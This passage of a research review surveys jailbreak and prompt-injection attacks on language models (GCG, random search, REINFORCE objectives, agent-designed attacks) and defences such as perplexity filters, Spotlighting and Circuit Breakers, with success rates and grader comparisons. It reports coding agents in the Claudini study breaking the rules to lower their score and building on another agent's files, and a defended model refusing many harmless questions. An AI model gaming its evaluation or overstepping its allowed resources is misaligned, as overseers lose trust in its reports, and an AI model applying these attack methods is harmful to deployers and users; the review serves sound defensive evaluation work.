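The attacks also reached a 100% success rate on the two larger Llama-2-Chat models, Vicuna-13B, Mistral-7B, Phi-3-Mini and Nemotron-4-340B. These models all date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are historical. A reply that gets a full score from GPT-4 as the grader would not necessarily help an attacker, although three other automatic graders also gave nearly perfect success rates in almost all cases.

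GCG had succeeded on only about half of such requests to Llama-2-Chat-7B. However, the layout makes the attacker's text much longer than GCG's 20 tokens, so the two attacks searched different sets of inputs.

Attack success on R2D2, a model trained against GCG's suffixes, depended heavily on the prompt template. The standard template succeeded 8% of the time, and adding random search and self-transfer raised this only to 12%. A template that included an example of the unwanted behaviour succeeded 90% of the time without search, and random search raised that to 100%.

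Anthropic did not reveal log-probabilities for its Claude models, so random search could not run on them. Andriushchenko and colleagues first tried suffixes they had optimized on GPT-4, which succeeded on all requests to Claude 3 Sonnet but on none to Claude 3 Opus or Claude 2.1. Testing only these suffixes would have made Claude 3 Opus look fully robust. But Anthropic's interface let users write the opening words of the model's reply, and combining this feature with the prompt layout gave a measured success rate of 100% on every Claude model tested. Claude 2.1 needed up to 100 attempts per request, and GPT-4 wrongly graded several of its replies as successes. Because this attack lets the user write text that a chat template normally reserves for the model, it provides little evidence about the strength of text search.

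Knowledge of a model can also reduce the number of texts an attack has to search. In a 2024 competition, participants had to find triggers planted in five versions of Llama-2-7B. Andriushchenko and colleagues reasoned that tokens in a trigger appear unusually often in the poisoned training data, so training should have moved their embeddings further than those of other tokens. They compared the five models' embedding tables and kept the tokens whose embeddings differed most. This left 33 to 62 candidates for four models and 480 for the fifth. With 50 candidates there are about 310 million five-token strings, while the whole vocabulary allows about 3 × 10²².

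Random search over these candidates won the competition. The organizers scored the models' replies for safety, and lower scores meant less safe replies. The total over the five models was 12.7 without a trigger, −30.2 with the triggers that random search found, and −37.5 with the planted triggers. Even the winning attack missed the stronger triggers that the organizers had planted.

### Changing what the search aims for

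Most attacks after GCG still minimized the target-prefix loss, which can be low even when the model doesn't comply. In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) describe a GCG suffix that gave the target phrase a probability above 60% on Google's Gemma 1.1 7B. The model then completed its reply harmlessly. An attack can nearly solve its optimization problem and still fail in this way, and a tester would count the failure as robustness.

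Xu and colleagues kept the target phrase and added a penalty for refusals that follow it. In the first stage of their attack the loss is

L₁(x) = −log p(target | x) + α log p(refusal | x, target)

where the refusal is one that the model gave earlier and α sets the weight of the penalty. The second term falls when the refusal becomes less likely. Once the reply starts close enough to the target phrase, the attack switches to a second loss, which penalizes whatever the model currently writes after the phrase. This pushes the search away from replies that open as the attacker wants but then avoid the harmful content. If refusals reappear for several steps in a row, the attack returns to the first loss.

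Geisler and colleagues replaced the target phrase with the average harmfulness of the model's replies. Their attack looks for the message x that maximizes

E[R(y, x)]

where y is a reply drawn from the model and R is a score from 0 to 1 that a judge model gives it. If the judge's scores are accurate probabilities, this average is simply the probability of a harmful reply. It counts any harmful reply, in whatever words the model finds natural.

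The difficulty is that sampled text has no usable gradient. Geisler and colleagues used REINFORCE, a standard method from reinforcement learning, to estimate one from K replies:

gradient ≈ Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄₋ᵢ) ∇ log p(yᵢ | x)

Here Rᵢ is the score of reply i and R̄₋ᵢ is the average score of the others. Suppose three replies score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. Their weights are 0.75, −0.30 and −0.45, so the attack makes the harmful reply more likely and the other two less likely. If every reply is a refusal, all the weights are close to zero, so Geisler and colleagues subtract a small constant to push the search away from all of them.

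The attack changes the objective in GCG and in a text version of PGD, which optimizes blends of tokens and rounds them to real ones. Because sampling is slow and an aligned model rarely gives a harmful reply at the start of an attack, each step uses at most four replies: the old fixed target, one random reply, the model's most probable reply, and the most probable harmful reply found so far. The attack was tested on 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, using that benchmark's judge.

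| Model | GCG, fixed target | GCG, judged replies | PGD, fixed target | PGD, judged replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

Geisler and colleagues kept the rest of each attack largely unchanged, so the improvements come mainly from the new objective. GCG's success rate more than doubled on Llama 3, and it rose from 2% to 23% on a version of Llama 3 with an added defence. PGD improved much less on Llama 2, and there was little room for improvement on Vicuna.

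The GCG-based attack used the same judge to guide the search and to grade the final results, so some successes could be replies that exploited the judge's errors. Geisler and colleagues found no systematic problem in randomly chosen examples. The PGD results are a partial check, because the PGD-based attack optimized against a different judge model from the same benchmark and still improved on every target.

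The new objective also needs more computation per step, because the model has to write replies and the judge has to score them. Ordinary GCG was therefore run for up to 5,000 steps, ten times the usual number. On Llama 3, attacks with the new objective succeeded more often than ordinary GCG for most running times.

GCG uses its objective twice, first to propose swaps through the gradient and then to choose the best candidate. A further test on Llama 3 separated these two uses. Proposing swaps at random and choosing among them with the new objective worked much better than ordinary GCG. Proposing swaps with the old gradient and choosing with the new objective also worked well. The improvement therefore came largely from choosing candidates better. Gradients still helped, since random proposals did worst whichever objective was used to choose among them.

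### Comparing search, layout and target

Ben-Tov and Sharif separated these influences with two experiments. One compared 14 search methods while keeping the target phrases and suffix position fixed. Each run was limited to 3 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, roughly the amount in one original GCG run. They attacked Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-4-26B with 15 harmful requests, starting each search from three different random strings. HotFlip came last, and GBDA and PEZ also trailed.

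PAL had the best average rank. It slightly changes how GCG picks candidates and tests 128 per step instead of GCG's 512, so it can take more steps for the same computation. MAC, which blends each new gradient with those from earlier steps, came second with an average rank of about 3.5, also ahead of GCG.

With this many runs, a gap of less than 1.48 ranks could easily be chance. PAL's lead over GCG was just above that threshold, but MAC's lead over GCG was below it. GCG's lead over RAL, the version of PAL that replaces the gradient with random numbers, was also below it, so an attacker who can read token probabilities but not gradients could do about as well as GCG. Ben-Tov and Sharif's combination of PAL with MAC's blended gradients ranked first, but its lead could also be chance.

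In this experiment, methods that ranked better on loss usually drew more harmful replies, with a rank correlation of 0.90, although a low loss does not guarantee a successful attack. The order depended little on the computation budget. PAL ranked first and HotFlip last even with a thirtieth of the computation. Methods that build the suffix token by token, however, did relatively well at small budgets and then stopped improving.

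In their second experiment, Ben-Tov and Sharif attacked only Gemma-3-12B, keeping MAC as the search method and changing the other parts of the attack one at a time. Each search optimized a suffix for one request, and they then added that suffix to 100 other requests. An automatic grader scored the replies for harmfulness, and the average score measured how widely the suffix worked.

- Replacing the loss with one that pushes target tokens ahead of their rivals, or adding a term that makes the model pay more attention to the suffix, gave no consistent gain.
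- Taking the target from a copy of the model whose refusals had been removed raised the median score to more than 1.5 times its original level.
- Starting from a hand-written instruction instead of random tokens more than doubled the median, but the results varied widely between runs.
- Using the written layout from Andriushchenko and colleagues gave the highest scores, with every suffix above 60%.

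The last result came mostly from the layout. Without any search, a row of twenty identical punctuation marks scored 2% when appended to the requests and 72% inside the layout. Optimizing the suffix inside the layout added at most about six percentage points. When the researchers optimized one suffix for ten requests at once, two of the attacks that used the layout scored lower than the layout alone.

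Search can still be necessary. On Llama-2 and Llama-3, the same layout scored 0% by itself, and random search raised it to 50% and 100% respectively. Those two models ran with a safety system prompt, and Gemma-3-12B may be easier to jailbreak with written instructions. How much a layout contributes therefore varies by model. A layout can also help a later search succeed by bringing the model close enough to compliance that small changes are enough.

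For the attacks that followed GCG, the evidence still points mainly to better layouts, starting points and targets. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, MAC's better search raised GCG's success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 54% to 56%. A variant called I-GCG reached 100% on the same model by using new target phrases, starting from suffixes that had worked on easier requests, and changing several tokens at once. Because I-GCG combined these changes, its result doesn't show how much the new targets contributed, but MAC's small gain suggests that a better search algorithm alone would not have reached 100%. Changing only the objective added 38 percentage points to GCG's rate on Llama 3, and changing the layout added 70 points on Gemma-3-12B.

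The largest gains from better search came earlier. HotFlip, GBDA and PEZ still did badly when Ben-Tov and Sharif gave them modern target phrases and a generous budget, so weak search explains much of the low attack success rates in early 2023. Nobody has measured the effects of better search and better target phrases together on the same models with the same grader, so their exact shares are unknown.

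Improvements of either kind spread slowly. Ben-Tov and Sharif point out that widely used benchmarks for testing defences have not adopted many of them, even years after their publication. A model can therefore look robust in a benchmark that runs GCG with its original target phrase, yet comply with the same requests when the attack uses a layout that was publicly available in 2024.

### Forcing random tokens

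Search matters more when the target is meaningless text, because no prompt layout alone makes a model likely to write it. *Claudini*, released in March 2026, uses such a task to compare search algorithms. The model must reply with ten tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary, and the attacker controls only a 15-token suffix. The task is solvable because 15 tokens leave room to write out the target and ask the model to repeat it.

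The task therefore works much like a test with a known solution, and published attacks did poorly on it. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the strongest of 33 existing methods reached an average loss of about 4. If the loss is an average per token, as its size suggests, the attack gave a typical target token a probability of about 2%. GPT-5.5, one of the models that the researchers used to design attacks, found within eight attempts that it could start the search from the target text itself. This gave a loss of 0.04, or a probability of about 96% per token, which shows that much better solutions existed than ordinary searches were finding.

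To compare the searches alone, *Claudini* removed the layouts, special target words and judges from attacks that used them. Random search, without its layout and first-word score, ranked 27th of the 33 methods. As part of a full attack, it had jailbroken every open model that Andriushchenko and colleagues tested. This supports the view that the 2024 success rates came less from a strong search algorithm than from the problem it was given. *Claudini* cautions that a low rank on this task does not make the complete attack weak.

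### Attacks designed by coding agents

The main experiment in *Claudini* used AI coding agents, which are language models that can write and run programs on their own, to try to improve the search. The agents wrote programs that search for attack strings rather than writing the strings themselves. An agent started with the code and results of the existing methods. It then repeatedly read the earlier results, wrote a new attack algorithm, ran it on a graphics processor under a fixed computing budget, and used the outcome to plan the next attempt.

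Claude Opus 4.6 carried out 100 such experiments, moving from Qwen-2.5-7B to Llama-2-7B and then to Gemma-7B when its progress slowed. For comparison, the researchers automatically tuned the settings of 25 published methods, with 100 trials each. They then tested the methods on new random targets and on two additional models. The best agent-designed methods reached an average loss of 1.85 across all five models, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned method and 3.23 for the best untuned one.

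The best agent-designed method was much better on most of these models, but not on Llama-2-7B. Its loss there was 4.49, worse than ordinary GCG at 4.15 and much worse than tuned GCG at 3.05.

The improvements carried over to a model and task that the agents had not used during development. Meta-SecAlign-70B is a version of Llama 3.3 that Meta trained to ignore instructions planted in untrusted text. Each of the 50 tests combined an ordinary user instruction with untrusted text containing a planted command and a 20-token suffix. An attack succeeded if the model replied with one fixed word instead of following the user's instruction. The best agent-designed methods succeeded in 100% of the tests, compared with 82% for the best tuned method from earlier research. On the 8-billion-parameter version, the best method from Claude Opus 4.6 reached 84% and the best from another model, Kimi K2.6, reached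 92%.

In a separate experiment, agents also developed attacks on an open safety classifier that worked better than existing methods on new requests.

Most of this progress came from combining and tuning known ideas. Claude's best method added a trick for scaling gradients inside the model to a published attack that gradually turns blends of tokens into single tokens. Optimizing relaxed tokens, as GBDA and PEZ do, therefore had more potential than their results suggested. Most of Claude's versions only changed settings. The few new ideas were mostly ways to escape when the search got stuck, such as changing some tokens at random after a long period without improvement.

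The library of 33 earlier methods was essential. Claude's best training loss was 0.12 with the full library, but 2.12 when it started with only GCG and internet access. The researchers think their set-up may also have limited originality, because an agent had to run a complete attack to test each idea.

Agents also found ways to improve their score without improving the attack. After one agent ran out of real improvements, it used longer suffixes than the rules allowed, tried many random seeds, and started new searches from its best earlier results. This lowered the loss on its training targets but did not help on new ones. In another run, an agent found the files of a second agent on the same computers and began building on the second agent's solutions, so the researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point.

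The researchers conclude that anyone proposing a defence should at least test it against attacks an agent has developed in this way. They also ask designers of new attacks to compare them with tuned versions of the old ones.

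## Did defences for language models repeat the mistake?

In September 2023, two months after GCG's release, *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild et al., 2023) tested simple versions of the main kinds of image defence (detection, preprocessing and adversarial training) on chat models. Jain and colleagues attacked all three with GCG suffixes, then attacked the detection and preprocessing defences again with methods adapted to each one. Image defences of these two kinds had nearly always failed against adapted attacks. The text versions held up much better, and Jain and colleagues suspected that this was partly because the attacks were weak.

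### Simple defences against a slow attack

GCG suffixes look like gibberish, so a program can search for gibberish. A perplexity filter uses a language model to measure how surprising the n tokens of a message are on average:

S(x) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The filter rejects any message whose S exceeds a threshold. Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest value among the AdvBench requests, so harmful requests in plain wording always pass. A windowed version applies the same test to each stretch of ten tokens. Suppose, for example, that ordinary tokens have a probability of 0.1 and gibberish tokens 0.0001, giving S values of 2.3 and 9.2. A message of 180 ordinary tokens and a 20-token gibberish suffix averages 3.0 and passes a filter with a threshold of 5. The windowed version catches it because a window inside the suffix averages 9.2.

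On five chat models, at most 1% of the GCG suffixes passed either filter. An attacker who knows about the filter can add its measure to the loss:

L = (1 − α) L_target + α L_perplexity

With α = 0.1, the suffixes almost always passed the simple filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. With a larger α, the attack did no better than plain harmful requests. An image attacker could normally satisfy both terms at once, as Carlini and Wagner did when they fooled classifiers and detectors together. The result also depended on the attack's settings, since shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 raised the average success rate from 32% to 52% and the share that passed the windowed filter from 17% to 32%. The filters also rejected between 6% and 9% of ordinary requests on average, which would be too many for most products.

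In the second defence, ChatGPT paraphrases each request before the chat model receives it, which usually removes the suffix. GCG's success rate on Vicuna fell from 79% to 5%, the same as for requests without a suffix. On Guanaco, another open model, it fell from 96% to 33%, close to the 31% for requests without a suffix. This time the adapted attack worked, though Jain and colleagues showed it for only a single example. They used GCG to find an input that made an open paraphrasing model return a chosen ten-token suffix exactly. An attacker without the paraphraser's weights would find this harder.

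The third defence randomly splits words into unusual tokens. It reduced GCG's success on Vicuna from 79% to 52%. Jain and colleagues tried to adapt the attack by building the suffix from single characters separated by spaces, but this version succeeded only 11% of the time, the same as with no attack. Because it was weaker than the GCG attack it was meant to improve on, its failure is almost no evidence of the defence's strength.

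Adversarial training was impractical because generating one GCG string could take hours. Jain and colleagues instead trained on harmful prompts written by people, and GCG's success rate fell from 96% to 95%.

They concluded that text differs from images mainly in how much computation an attack needs. They estimated that GCG needed 100,000 to a million times as much as an image attack. A defence that requires attackers to use even more computation could have practical value, especially when they can't see the filter or the model's weights. But they also acknowledged that the filter looked strong partly because the optimizers were poor, and wrote that this weakness "may rapidly change in the future. Or it may not." If much better optimizers appeared, they expected language models to be in much the same position as image classifiers.

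Better attacks did appear. In the tests by Chen and colleagues described earlier, a search that targeted Llama 3 and a filter for unnatural text at the same time succeeded on nearly every request. Other attackers replaced gibberish with ordinary sentences written by a language model. A perplexity filter has little to detect in such sentences, and a paraphrase probably preserves whatever in the meaning made the attack work.

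### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues tested this on a larger scale in October 2025. They chose 12 published defences, most of which had reported success rates near zero. The original evaluations had either replayed a fixed list of known attack prompts or run a general method such as GCG without adapting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues used existing ideas for attacks but tuned them to each defence and gave them larger budgets. All of the attacks repeat the same loop, which proposes candidate texts, scores them against the defended system, keeps the best, and uses the results to make new proposals. They differ in who or what makes the proposals:

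- The gradient attack is GCG.
- The reinforcement learning attack trains a language model to write attacks. In each session it makes five attempts, seeing the reply and a score after each. Its weights are updated after groups of sessions.
- The search attack keeps a pool of candidate texts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites the promising ones using a critic model's comments. It may query the target up to 800 times.
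- The human attackers were more than 500 participants in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

They did not run every attack on every defence. For each one they chose the attacks they thought most likely to work.

Three of the defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching protect AI agents from prompt injection, the planting of instructions in text that the agent reads. Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special delimiters, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for such agents, the fixed attack succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time, while the search attack exceeded 95% against both defences. Nasr and colleagues also ran both attacks on 80 scenarios without any defence, which helps to interpret these rates:

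| Model | Attack | No defence | Spotlighting | Prompt Sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed | 30% | 28% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Fixed | 35% | 28% | 25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Search | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | Fixed | 5% | 1% | 4% |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | Search | 96% | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | Fixed | 0% | 0% | 0% |
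| GPT-5 Mini | Search | 75% | 47% | 69% |

The 1% figure is for Spotlighting on Meta-SecAlign, a model already trained to ignore injected instructions. Without Spotlighting, the fixed attack reached only 5% on that model, so adding the defence blocked the attack in about three more scenarios out of 80. On GPT-5 Mini the fixed attack never succeeded, with or without a defence, so it cannot measure what a defence adds. ARCA's distant attack on LLaMA and Vicuna had the same problem in 2023, because it nearly always failed on both.

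The search attack succeeds on most undefended scenarios, so an effective defence could noticeably lower its success rate. The two defences barely changed the rate on three of the models. Spotlighting may have helped on GPT-5 Mini, where the rate fell from 75% to 47%, but the search ran only once per scenario and its results vary a lot between runs. Nasr and colleagues believe that several parallel runs would also raise the rates on GPT-5 Mini, but they did not test this.

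The third prompting defence, RPO, adds text to the prompt that its designers optimized against known jailbreaks. On HarmBench requests, the reinforcement learning attack succeeded against it 98% of the time and the gradient attack 96%.

The defences that train the model did no better. Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. The agent-designed attacks in *Claudini* later had a 100% success rate on a different test of the same model. StruQ, which also trains a model to ignore planted instructions, failed in every case that Nasr and colleagues tried. Detectors placed around the model also mostly failed once attackers could use the detectors' feedback.

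A test of MELON measured how much knowing the defence helps an attacker. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, MELON attributes the call to planted text. An automated search for attack text succeeded 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 when the attacker did not know about this check. When the attacker had the full description of MELON, the rate rose to 95%, because the search found text that had different effects in the two runs. Testing only the first attack would therefore have understated the success rate by 19 percentage points, even though that attack was strong.

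### Circuit Breakers, tested again and again

Circuit Breakers has been independently tested more than any other trained defence. The company Gray Swan released the method's code and models in 2024. The method trains a model to disrupt the internal representations that lead to harmful output, whatever the prompt. Its developers claimed it would stop even strong attacks that were not used in training. Other researchers found weaknesses soon afterwards.

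A few days after the release, the research group Confirm Labs pointed out in a post, *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, that every attack in the original evaluation had optimized for a target phrase that agrees to help. The group kept token-level search but changed the target to the first line of a plausible harmful answer, and found the model moderately vulnerable. A second attack, which chose tokens by comparing the model's internal activations with those of a more harmful copy, broke it easily, even when the attack text also had to be fluent. The group also reported that the model refused 38.5% of a set of harmless but suspicious-sounding questions, up from 4% before the defence was added. Some of the added robustness may therefore come from refusing more requests that look dangerous, whether or not they are.

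The evidence for the first weakness was thin, because the group had tried a few targets on one request. A critic in the discussion of *Breaking Circuit Breakers* compared this to tuning a setting on one sample and then testing on the same sample. One of the post's writers replied that the working target had been only the fourth attempt. Later tests supply broader evidence:

| Attack on Circuit Breakers | Source | Success rate |
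|---|---|---|
| GCG with access to the weights | *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks* | 2.5% |
| Universal suffix that also suppresses refusal | *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks* | 25% |
| Embedding attack, two of six settings | *Improving Large Language Model Safety* | 2% and 12% |
| Embedding attack with three changes | *Revisiting JBShield* | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning | Nasr and colleagues | 100% |

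These tests used different requests and graders, so small differences between rows mean little. The first pair comes from *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, which presents an attack called IRIS. IRIS adds a term to the objective that suppresses the model's internal refusal signal, and it succeeded ten times as often as GCG. GCG had access to the model's weights, so it should have done at least as well as a suffix built to work across models and requests. Its 2.5% success rate was probably due to a failure of the search.

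The embedding attacks optimize soft prompts, which are vectors that match no real tokens. Users can't type these vectors into a chat window, but gradient descent works well on them and the attack is unbounded, so a low success rate is a warning sign of gradient masking. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites a test by Schwinn and Geisler that made three changes to the original attack and raised its success rate to 100% on both released models.

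*Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) reports embedding attacks with six settings. One setting succeeded 2% of the time on Circuit Breakers and 20% on a rival defence called RepBend, while another succeeded 12% and 2% of the time, respectively. A tester who used only one setting could have ranked either defence first. The highest success rate against the paper's own defence was 2%. That figure may be too low, because the same six settings made Circuit Breakers look far more robust than Schwinn and Geisler found it.

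### People against programs

PGD and its variants found adversarial pictures far more reliably than a person could by hand, but people still have the advantage on text. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) used 240 HarmBench requests to test four defences built on Llama 3. Experienced testers at Scale AI each had up to 30 minutes per request and could talk to the model over several turns. If the first tester succeeded only partly, or a reviewer rejected the result, another tester started from scratch.

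Against the three open defences, which included Circuit Breakers, human testers' success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than the combined rate of six automated attacks, including GCG and AutoPrompt. The combined rate counted a request as broken if any of the six succeeded. Automated attacks had a 0% success rate against the fourth defence, Gray Swan's closed model Cygnet, in its developers' tests, but human testers broke it on 70.4% of requests. They also succeeded more often against Cygnet than against Circuit Breakers, although Cygnet had appeared more robust under automated attacks.

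Li and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly. More than 91% of the successful human attacks took more than one turn, while each automated attack was limited to a single message. This difference in the rules let the human testers search a larger set of inputs, which explains part of the gap. Li and colleagues also didn't run automated attacks on Cygnet themselves.

Nasr and colleagues made a closer comparison on 29 AgentDojo scenarios that both the search attack and the competition had covered. At least one participant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. The number of participants explains part of this gap. Up to several hundred people tried each scenario, while the search had one run with no restarts. If each of 100 people had a 3% chance of breaking a defence, at least one would succeed about 95% of the time. Three participants attempted all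 29 scenarios, and the search did better than two of them. The best of the three succeeded in 75%, about two more scenarios than the search.

The 100% human success rate means that all 29 scenarios had a successful attack, so the search missed an existing attack in the 31% where it failed, though a typical person isn't necessarily a stronger attacker than the program. The competition therefore works as a known-solution test, with people supplying the solutions. The search seems to stall when it stops producing new ideas. It usually made little progress after 100 to 200 queries, and the researchers noticed no completely new strategy in its attempts. Many different people are more likely to try unrelated ideas.

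Nasr and colleagues used the gradient attack on only one of the 12 defences because they consider such attacks on text still unreliable. They cite the two old problems, that gradients poorly predict the effect of swapping a token and that rounding to real tokens weakens the attack. They recommend attacks that write and revise text directly. GCG's success rate against RPO was 96%, close to reinforcement learning's 98%, so a gradient attack can still be adequate for a particular defence, but a tester can't tell in advance when it will be.

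### Is it enough to make an attack expensive?

One could accept all of these results and still argue that a defence is useful if it makes attacks take more work. One commenter on the Confirm Labs post took this view, saying it would be a very strong result against GCG if Circuit Breakers forced an attacker to run GCG four times as often per success and to write a target phrase by hand for each request. Someone defending the post replied that a method sold as adversarially robust should be judged by its worst case, so even a single break matters.

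Nasr and colleagues take the second position. They ask whether a defence works at all and leave it to other research to measure how much computation breaking it takes. They accept that some security depends on how much computation an attack needs, since encryption is secure only because nobody has enough computing power to break it. But many attackers can afford to run an attack for a day on a cluster of graphics processors.

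This answer is most convincing when attackers can work in private and reuse what they find. If a developer publishes a model's weights, no operator can limit the number of attempts, and anyone can reuse a suffix that one person finds. Jain and colleagues note that someone with the weights could also train the model further to remove its alignment, and would then need no adversarial input. Dangerous information has to leak only once, so it is little reassurance that each request takes an attacker a lot of effort on average.

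The effort and money an attack takes matter more when each attack needs a new search against a live service. The operator can limit queries, close suspicious accounts and change the defence after noticing an attack. A filter that adds $50 to the cost of each fraudulent message would ruin a spammer who earns a few cents from each, but would not stop a thief targeting one company's bank account. One challenge in the competition suggests that a defence can make attacks take more attempts. About one submission in nine succeeded against a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without MELON, compared with about one in 250 with it. People still broke the defence, but a service that blocked users after 20 suspicious attempts would have stopped many of them.

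Any claim that a defence makes attacks take more effort also needs evidence, and there is little for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. When the search attack succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it took a median of 13 queries with no defence and 14 with either one. On Meta-SecAlign the median was 37 with or without them. On GPT-5 Mini it rose from 58 to 73.5 with Spotlighting but fell to 38 with Prompt Sandwiching. These medians leave out the scenarios in which the search failed, and each query also requires computation by the model that writes the attacks. Even so, 14 queries is far fewer than the 256,000 in a GCG run.

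Breaking a defence also takes less computation once someone invents a better attack. Jain and colleagues listed as an open problem whether anyone could prove a minimum amount of computation for breaking a given defence. Without such a proof, an estimate of the computation needed applies only to the best attack the tester knew.

### How close is the parallel with images?

The clearest parallel with early image defences is that many designers of language-model defences in 2024 and 2025 reported results against attacks that were not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues consider the newer evaluations worse than those of a decade earlier, because many only replay a fixed list of prompts. This is a little harsh, since almost no image paper of 2017 included an adaptive attack either, but the designers of language-model defences could have learned from the image papers. Jain and colleagues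 did. They adapted their attacks to three defences and acknowledged that the attacks might be too weak.

StruQ, Meta-SecAlign and Circuit Breakers failed in the same way as the image detector of 2017. They learned to handle the examples in their training, which came from simple rules and optimization procedures, but reinforcement learning and search attacks found examples they could not handle. Training against a strong attack worked for images, but doing the same for text requires an attack that is as fast and reliable, and nobody has one. R2D2 had a flaw similar to that of one-step adversarial training on images. It was trained against GCG, but it still complied with every request when Andriushchenko and colleagues used a different prompt layout and random search.

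Image and text attacks tend to fail for different reasons. Image attacks worked well on ordinary networks, so when PGD failed against a defended one, the defence had usually blocked the gradient. Text attacks often fail even on models with no defence. A low success rate on a defended chat model may therefore have nothing to do with the defence, and testers have to run the same attack without the defence to find out.

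Image researchers could also run AutoAttack as a minimum standard, with an agreed limit on how much an image could be changed. AutoAttack could still miss weaknesses. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* reports that it succeeded on 52% of CIFAR-100 images, while an adaptive attack succeeded on more than 85%. Language-model defences have no common test of this kind. Nasr and colleagues used each defence's original benchmark and warn that their attack success rates are not comparable between defences. They think the work now resembles computer security, where experts write a new attack for each system, more than research on adversarial images.

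Testing has since improved only partly. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that adapts its injections to each defence, was built because most evaluations of agent defences still used fixed attack strings. Some of the ten defences it tested provided protection, especially those that restrict the whole system instead of relying on the model to recognize an attack. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets from nine defended configurations. Every defence that relied on the model eventually leaked them. A filter in ordinary program code that checked each reply before the user saw it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

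Such a filter suits a secret that a program can recognize, but a filter for every harmful answer a chat model might give would be harder to write. Nasr and colleagues left out another kind of system-level defence, in which the agent commits to a plan before reading any untrusted text. Their attacks would have failed in most scenarios, because planted text can't change the plan afterwards. These defences work only for tasks that an agent can plan in advance, so they make the agent noticeably less useful.

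## Can a measured attack success rate mislead in both directions?

A weak search makes a success rate too low. Wrongly graded replies can raise it again, which adds a term to the earlier formula:

measured rate = share of targets with an adversarial input − share where the test missed it + share wrongly counted as successes

A measured attack success rate can be too low because the search never tried an adversarial input, or because the model happened to refuse the one time it was tried. The rate can also be too high if the grader counts failed attacks as successes, and in early work this error was often large.

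### Replies without a refusal phrase

The simplest grader checks each reply against a list of refusal phrases and counts the attack as a success if the reply contains none of them. Jain and colleagues published their list of 29 phrases. Some are obvious, such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", but the list also includes "Hello!", "OpenAI", "I'm just" and "illegal".

Checking replies against a list of refusal phrases produces errors in both directions. A reply of random words counts as a successful attack, and so does "I won't help with that", because neither contains a listed phrase. A complete set of instructions for a fraud counts as a failure if it mentions that the fraud is illegal. In one of Jain and colleagues' examples, Vicuna answered a garbled request by apologizing and saying it did not understand the question. This counts as a failure because of the apology, but would have counted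 as a success if Vicuna had only asked for more context.

The list also gives high scores when nobody is attacking. It counted 95% of plain harmful requests to Alpaca-7B, a model trained to follow instructions, as successful attacks, and 96% with a GCG suffix added. For Falcon-7B-Instruct, the rate was 78% without the suffix and 70% with it. Reported alone, the 70% would make the suffix look like a fairly strong attack, even though it lowered the rate.

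Carlini and colleagues used a stricter test, which searched replies for a toxic phrase. Among the replies they read, fewer than ten passed this test but were hardly harmful. In one, Vicuna swore at the user, then immediately said it was kidding and was programmed to be polite. The researchers warned that they would need a more careful definition once attacks began to work.

### Graders compared with people

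In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a published claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic jailbroke GPT-4 43% of the time. They read the full replies and found most of them vacuous or incoherent. They then measured how far common graders differ from people. Five paid labellers scored 1,361 replies from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully jailbroken), and the researchers took the median as the true score. The replies came from 17 jailbreak methods, 60 forbidden requests and four models. The researchers included Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training, because the other three resisted most of the jailbreaks and testing the graders required enough harmful replies.

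| Grader | Average error against people | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Matching refusal phrases | +0.484 | −0.394 |
| GPT-4 Judge, a prompt for rating harm | +0.208 | 0.157 |
| The grader from the PAIR attack | +0.152 | 0.249 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.161 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.012 | 0.846 |

An error of +0.484 is almost half the length of the 0-to-1 scale. The last column shows how closely each grader's ranking of the jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the labellers' ranking, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Phrase matching tended to rank weaker jailbreaks above stronger ones, so it would mislead even a tester who only wanted to know which of two attacks was stronger. The moderation tool underestimated how well the jailbreaks worked, probably because it looks for offensive content and dangerous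 instructions can be polite.

StrongREJECT asks a language model three questions about each reply and combines the answers:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

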